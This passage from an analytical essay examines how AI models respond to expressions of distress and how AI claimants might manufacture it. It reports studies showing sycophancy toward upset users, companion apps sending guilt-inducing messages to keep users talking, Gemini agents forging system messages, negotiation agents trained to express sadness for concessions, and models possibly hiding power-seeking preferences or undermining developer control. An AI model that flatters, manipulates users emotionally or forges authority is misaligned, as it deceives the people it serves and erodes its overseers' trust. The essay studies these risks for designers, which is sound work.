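The evidence doesn't give a designer one number to use. A 10 percent increase in benefits changes claims or time off work by about 3 or 4 percent, and most of that change probably involves little or no extra suffering. For kidnapping, the estimates range from 26 to 87 percent more incidents. If that were the whole difference between never paying and always paying, *a* would be between about 0.3 and 0.9, below the 1.5 at which refusing became better in the earlier example. But even countries with a reputation for paying had recorded concessions in fewer than a quarter of cases, so a responder that always paid might attract many more kidnappings. For intervention and orphanages, there is good evidence that some people have used others' suffering in this way, but no reliable estimate of how many.

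In the worst cases, the claimant is an organized group. The KLA could plan for years, obtain weapons and wait for foreign governments to take an interest. Guerrillas in Argentina could move to another target when one refused. A person with a bad back can't do much of this, and has less to gain from a response than a movement that hopes to win a country.

In the worst cases, the person who hopes to gain usually makes someone else suffer most of the harm. This fits the earlier model, in which people who cultivated their own distress suffered more even after the responder gave them extra relief. An orphanage director, for example, still eats well however hungry the children are. Vernon shows that some people will accept a terrible injury to themselves for enough money, but far more will accept such an injury to someone else.

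The predictability of relief also matters. Certain relief reduced the demand for flood insurance more than uncertain relief did, and Bosnia's leaders waited for a promise of recognition before declaring independence. Claimants act on the response they expect, which may differ from the one they get. The Bosnian leaders expected a quick rescue, and tens of thousands of people died before one came. A responder can therefore cause people to manufacture suffering even if it ends up refusing them.

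These conditions come partly from cases that researchers chose because something had gone badly wrong, so they are more useful as warning signs than as a formula. The evidence on kidnapping adds another condition, that claimants have little reason to fear punishment.

An AI responder would probably be more predictable than a government, since claimants can try the same request on it many times and share what works. This is a reason to expect a stronger effect than in human institutions. But the effect also depends on how much claimants can gain. People are unlikely to provoke deadly violence for a benefit as small as a quiet room, and most people who deal with an office AI have no organization to help them. If the AI decides who receives millions of dollars of aid, its claimants are much more comparable to rebels and orphanage directors.

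The evidence the AI accepts also affects whether people produce suffering. Better checks against false reports favour people who cultivate distress, since their reports are true. If the AI insists on seeing hungry children, someone may keep children hungry, unless the AI also looks at who caused the hunger and who will control the relief.

The political group that builds AIs to suffer when exposed to certain opinions would meet nearly all of these conditions. It is organized, it does not suffer itself, and it could study the responder before building the AIs. It would also need only a computer to create victims, with no army or police force to retaliate against them, provided that the AIs could really suffer. Human institutions have never faced a claimant who could create new victims so easily, so the risk here may be much greater than in the cases they have dealt with.

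## AI models as responders to distress and as claimants

Governments and insurers have dealt with claimants for generations, whereas AI models have only recently begun to decide who gets help. But researchers can test AI models more precisely than they can test governments or insurers, by sending a model the same plea hundreds of times and changing only how distressed it sounds. AI models can also make claims of their own, and in some of these experiments AI models both made the claims and responded to them.

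### When another AI says it is struggling

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how five models treat other models. They did the work at Anthropic, which makes Claude Opus 4.8, one of the five. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others, for the others' own sake. In seven settings, a model could, for example, comfort an AI working under it, give up its place in a queue for computing time, or add protections for a model it was experimenting on. Claude Opus 4.8 took such actions 38 percent of the time on average, compared with 27 to 32 percent for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3.

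One test varied only the distress in a message. Claude had about 12 minutes left in a working session and needed nearly all of them to finish its own task when a message arrived from another agent working on a difficult mathematical proof. Claude could reply or keep working. Cassel and colleagues wrote five versions of the message and ran each 150 times, giving the sender one of five model names, including an invented one.

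| Distress | What the sender reports | Claude replied |
|---|---|---|
| None | Steady progress | 2 of 150 (1.3%) |
| Mild | Slower progress than hoped, but a possible way forward | 0 of 150 (0%) |
| Moderate | A long time without success, and a fresh start | 1 of 150 (0.7%) |
| High | Hours of being stuck, frustration, and doubt about finishing | 142 of 150 (94.7%) |
| Extreme | Hours of being stuck, exhaustion, and a feeling of failure | 150 of 150 (100%) |

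A claimant could easily exploit a response like this. A moderately frustrated agent could get the same attention as a desperate one by changing a sentence, and Claude had no way to check which it was.

But the messages differ in more than distress. In the first three, the sender is making progress or trying again, while in the last two it is stuck and doubts that it can finish. A separate model that rated distress from 0 to 3 gave the moderate and high versions the same score. Claude may therefore have been responding to an apparent need for help, which is a better reason to reply than distress. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing Claude's responses to a miserable message from an agent with a good plan and a calm one from an agent that is stuck.

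Claude was also far less helpful when nobody explicitly gave it the choice. In a longer version of the test, the struggling agent posted on a forum that Claude could read while working. Claude comforted or praised the agent in 15 percent of sessions and offered to help in 3 percent.

Posting more often didn't bring more sympathy either. As the struggling agent, with a different model as the responder, Grok posted 6,730 messages over 80 sessions and received support in only one session. Most of its posts were repetitive status updates, and one Gemini model reported them to its operator as disruptive.

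### Cost, names and instructions

Claude helps less when helping has greater downsides. In another test, it monitored a conversation in which one AI was insulting another, and could either step in or let it continue. Cassel and colleagues told Claude how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it stepped in.

| Conversations left unreviewed | Claude stepped in |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 100% |
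| 3 | 92% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 30 | 48% |
| 60 | 35% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 200 | 18% |

This is roughly what one would hope for from a responder with many claimants, since the unreviewed conversations might also contain abuse. It also limits how much a single claimant can extract. However, the table covers only three of the test's six conversations. In the other three, Claude stepped in at least 80 percent of the time, whatever it had to give up to do so.

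The gradual decline also lets a claimant succeed by asking repeatedly. If a responder helps half the time at a given price, a claimant who can make three independent attempts has a seven in eight chance of getting help at least once. A responder that weighed the same facts the same way every time would switch from helping to refusing at a single price.

The recipient's name also mattered. In a purchasing task, Claude held the whole budget and could give up one of its own items so that another agent could buy everything on its list. Claude gave the money in 55 percent of sessions when the other agent appeared as Claude Opus 4.8, and in 21 percent when it appeared as GPT-5.5. Which model was behind the name made no significant difference. The researchers chose the names, so no recipient could lie about its identity, but an agent that could choose its own name would have a good reason to call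 itself Claude. In the monitoring test, however, an apparent preference for agents named Claude almost disappeared when the researchers repeated the test.

Small differences between tasks could matter even more than the recipient's name. GPT-5.5 gave to the other agent in 3 percent of sessions in the purchasing task, but in 95 percent of sessions in a similar task about sharing computing capacity. In both tasks, a modest sacrifice allowed the other agent to finish all its work. One plausible reason is that the purchasing instructions included an order to complete the assigned task and a reminder that money given away would not be available for the model's own list. This is fairly encouraging for designers, because it suggests that plainly stating what the resources are for can make a model much less generous to claimants.

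Claude also offered sympathy more readily than resources. It comforted an insulted subordinate in 69 percent of episodes, but gave up only about 19 percent of its jobs when another agent needed its place in a queue. This helps protect it from exploitation, because someone who only wants the computing time gains little from sympathy.

None of this shows that concern for others causes the help. Cassel and colleagues say that the models might be following human norms of politeness, extending their usual helpfulness, or avoiding anything that resembles harm. The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test, although such a suspicion appeared in less than 1 percent of transcripts. The cause hardly matters to a claimant, who can exploit a model that helps out of politeness as easily as one that helps out of concern.

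The study didn't directly test exploitation, because the researchers gave no claimant the task of faking distress or learning which pleas worked. Even so, agents playing the recipient in the queue task forged ten system messages telling the other agent to cancel its jobs. All ten came from Gemini, and the targets generally recognized the forgeries and refused. A false system message is easier to expose than false distress, though, because the target can check whether the system sent it.

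### When a user is upset

People can influence models by mentioning their feelings, even without asking for anything. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model first judged the post as a stranger's story, then answered the same post as if the user had sent it. In the second answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out 28 percent of the criticisms it had made of the stranger, and Llama 3.3 left out 46 percent.

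The share of criticisms held back rose by a further 12.9 percentage points on average when a background note described the user as lonely, and by 10.3 points when it described the user as distressed. But it also rose by 7.8 points when the note described the user as joyful, so most of the effect may come from mentioning any feeling. The effect also depended on how the model learned about the distress. Claude was among the models least affected by background notes, but the share it held back rose by 16 points when users told it directly that they were distressed.

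In responses to 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions, the models rarely went from disagreeing to agreeing and more often stopped taking a position. When the user was distressed, the rate at which GPT-4o stopped taking a position rose by 58 points among the opinions it had originally opposed.

In the office, this could matter when two colleagues each accuse the other of breaking the booking rules. An AI that holds back criticism of whoever is upset will favour that person's version of events. It is less clear whether it would also give that person the quiet room, because holding back criticism takes nothing from anyone else in the experiment, but giving one person the room stops the others from using it.

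Training can make this weakness worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to write more warmly and tested them on factual and medical questions. The warm versions' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, compared with 6.8 for questions with no personal details. Two models trained to be colder did about as well as the originals or better, so the extra errors probably came from the warmth rather than from additional training in general.

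This leaves a sad person who wants accurate medical advice worse off. But the warm models were also more likely to accept users' false beliefs, which would help a claimant who wrongly insists that the rules entitle them to the room. Li and colleagues suggest training models to keep an empathetic tone separate from their judgment of what the user did. An office AI could similarly be kind to everyone who is upset and decide on other grounds who gets the room.

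### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, generally favors good judgment over strict rules. It makes an exception where errors would be severe, where judgment may not be reliable enough, or where a lack of firm commitments "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". That last reason is the case for policy-level evaluation. The document also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and ask which way of responding would be best overall, an approach that suits a model that makes the same decision many times.

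Claude's behaviour in the test with five messages doesn't obviously follow from that advice. If many agents could send the message about being stuck for hours, and some were exaggerating, dropping its own work for nearly all of them might not be Claude's best policy. Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns that a third party may mislead an assistant into pursuing the wrong objective, for example by hiding malicious instructions in a website. It also says that a model can empathize with a user but shouldn't change its position just to agree with them. GPT-5 fell short of that aim in Li and colleagues' experiment. It held back 41 percent of its criticisms of a person once that person became the user, even before anyone mentioned feelings.

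### Signs of feeling that a model can learn from text

The responder may not know whether an AI claimant can feel anything at all, which is a harder question than whether the claimant is exaggerating.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described the "gaming problem" in *What Has Feelings?* (2023). Scientists look for signs of pain in animals, such as tending a wound or giving up food to avoid a shock. These count as evidence because animals haven't learned them from human descriptions of pain. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about pain, so it can produce the signs whether or not it feels anything.

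Learning these signs helps a model predict text, most of which is written by people. As Anthropic explains in a summary of its research on emotion concepts, predicting such text well requires some grasp of how emotions work. A model may therefore form internal representations of fear or sadness that affect its behaviour. Its expressions of distress could then reflect these representations, but this wouldn't show that the model suffers.

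An AI model might inflate its distress, reporting more than it feels, without lying. A person who calls a mild backache agony knows roughly how bad it is, but a model that describes agony might have no feeling to compare the description with and no intention to mislead. Tests for human malingering wouldn't help much, since they look for differences between people who are in pain and people who are pretending.

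Denials are no more reliable, because developers can also train a model to say it has no feelings. Birch has since argued that researchers should look for evidence in how a system processes information, because a system can't simply copy its way of processing from text. That would be better evidence than a report, but researchers disagree about which kinds of processing matter, and some think only living things can be conscious. For now, a responder that minimizes suffering has to act on a rough probability that an AI's distress is real.

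### Training that rewards expressed distress

Even if a model began with no tendency to express distress, training could give it one. It is less obvious that expressing distress gets a model better results. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) told AI buyers and sellers which emotion to show, then had them bargain over 350 products. Buyers showing happiness did better overall than those showing sadness or fear.

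| Buyer's emotion | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Average discount in those deals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Sadness | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% |

Frightened buyers got the largest discounts when they reached a deal, but they reached so few that their average discount over all negotiations was about 0.6 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for neutral buyers and 2.9 percent for happy ones. The instructions also changed how buyers bargained, and a buyer's emotion mainly affected whether the buyer accepted an offer, so these figures don't show that sellers ignored the buyers' fear. Deals were rare partly because half of the negotiations gave buyers a budget below the seller's costs. The models were older ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

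An agent that can choose when to express sadness may do better than one that is always sad. *EmoMAS* (2026) describes sadness as a tactic that human negotiators use to win concessions. In *EmoDistill* (2026), Long, Zhao and colleagues trained an agent to choose among 28 emotional labels, including neutral, at each turn of a negotiation. They started with 8,000 practice negotiations in each of four areas, including debt collection and surgery scheduling. One part of the system learned which emotion to express, and a second part, a small language model, learned to put it into words. The first part's reward rose when the other side conceded more than the agent did, with a bonus for reaching an agreement and a penalty for failing to.

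The trained agent did better than an untrained one in most settings, and did substantially worse overall when the researchers removed the emotions. The reward didn't depend on whether the agent felt what it expressed. If expressing sadness led the other side to concede, training would make the agent more likely to express sadness at that point in the next negotiation, even if it had no plan to deceive anyone.

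Commercial chatbots already use distress to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 conversations in which users said goodbye to companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character. The companion replied with a manipulative message in roughly two in five of these conversations. Some messages made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others said the companion needed them. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such tactics led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye.

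People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, so pity may explain only a small part of the effect. The tactics also made people more likely to want to quit the app, which gives companies some reason to avoid them. One app in the study didn't use them at all, so training on human text doesn't inevitably produce them.

A user who stays to comfort a sad AI companion is much like the responder in Topan's moral hijacking. The company gains from the extra conversation whether or not the companion feels anything. If the companion did suffer when people left, the company would have created a real need that its customers could meet only by using the product more.

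### Claimants built to order

A maker could go much further by building what Shulman and Bostrom call super-beneficiaries, which would gain far more from resources than humans do. Evolution has limited how intensely humans can feel and want things, but a designer might be able to choose those limits for an artificial mind. Shulman and Bostrom also consider "super-patients", minds whose interests would count for more than a human's even if their feelings were no stronger.

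Doubt about whether an AI feels anything only partly protects people from this kind of claimant. Suppose an AI joins the hundred people who each have distress 10 and share 500 units of relief, and the responder thinks the AI is 10 percent likely to have feelings. If the AI reports a distress of 10, the responder counts it as 1 and gives the AI nothing, because each person still has 5 units of distress. If it reports 60, it gets about 9.1 units of relief, while each person gets 4.9. The AI's maker can therefore make up for doubt by having it report more distress, much as a threatener does by threatening something worse.

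The maker only needs to create a reasonable chance of suffering. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) hold that a system merits moral consideration if our evidence leaves a non-negligible probability that it has interests of its own. They argue for delaying the creation of such systems until developers know how to avoid mistreating them. This standard is sensible for preventing cruelty, but if it also gave the system a claim on other people's resources, someone could meet it deliberately, perhaps with a cheap program that has just enough of the features experts associate with feeling.

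Some features that prompt an AI's concern may be easier to fake than others. When Cassel and colleagues asked Claude to build experiments on 66 models of different sizes, it expressed more concern for the larger ones, although it knew their sizes only from their names. This isn't unreasonable, since size might be related to the capacity to suffer. But a developer who wanted sympathy for a model could put a larger number in its name.

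Copying an AI requires no exaggeration. Bradley and Saad point out that developing advanced AI systems would take far more computing power than running them, so a developer could produce many of them soon after making the first. Suppose the responder is certain that an AI has distress 10, and its maker runs 100 copies. With 200 claimants instead of 100, everyone gets 2.5 units instead of 5, and each one's suffering rises from 12.5 to about 28. With 900 copies, the AIs receive 450 of the 500 units. A cap on how much distress anyone can report wouldn't prevent this, because every copy would report its distress accurately.

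The responder could give all the copies one share between them. That removes the reason to make copies for profit, but if the copies really suffer, those that already exist go without help because of what their maker did. Shulman and Bostrom's bond would avoid this if the maker had to post it before running the copies.

### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

One proposal is for developers to satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources. For example, training might leave a model with a preference for high scores on its tasks. Its developers could offer it a choice between a fixed score and a gamble on the highest score, and raise the fixed score until the model prefers it to the gamble. They would then give the model that fixed score on every task, plus a small bonus for good work, unless they caught it undermining their control. The model would have little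 to gain by cheating, and might put more effort into work that people can't easily check.

This arrangement rewards cooperation rather than distress. Once the developers have fixed the reward, the model can't increase it by becoming miserable or threatening to. It could still try to get a larger reward at the start by turning down fixed scores it would have accepted. The proposal relies on the model having reason to be honest because it knows the developers mean to give it what it wants. That works if the model wants only a little, but a model that would always like more has the same reason to exaggerate as any other claimant.

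Satisfying a model's easily satisfied preferences could also be dangerous if it has others. If a model has a preference for power as well as for high scores, giving it high scores could leave it freer to pursue power. Some models also don't state their preferences. In two trials of the idea, Claude Opus 4.6 largely denied having preferences of its own, although in one of them it accepted a donation to charity.

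Costs that are trivial for one model can be large for millions of copies. At $50 per task, for example, a million tasks cost $50 million. Even a score can be expensive if meeting the model's preferences requires developers to carry out the training calculations that go with it, which could raise the cost of running the model by about 70 percent. Developers should therefore judge what is cheap by the number of copies they expect to run.

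Like treatment for the office hum, the safest relief helps almost no one except the sufferer. When Cassel and colleagues asked Claude to build experiments that set other models impossible tasks, 29 percent of the time it gave those models a way to leave without being asked to. An exit helps a model that suffers from the task, but gives nothing to a person who made the model suffer to get money or political concessions. To gain anything, that person would have to build an AI that leaving wouldn't help, such as one that suffers from knowing that violet exists anywhere.
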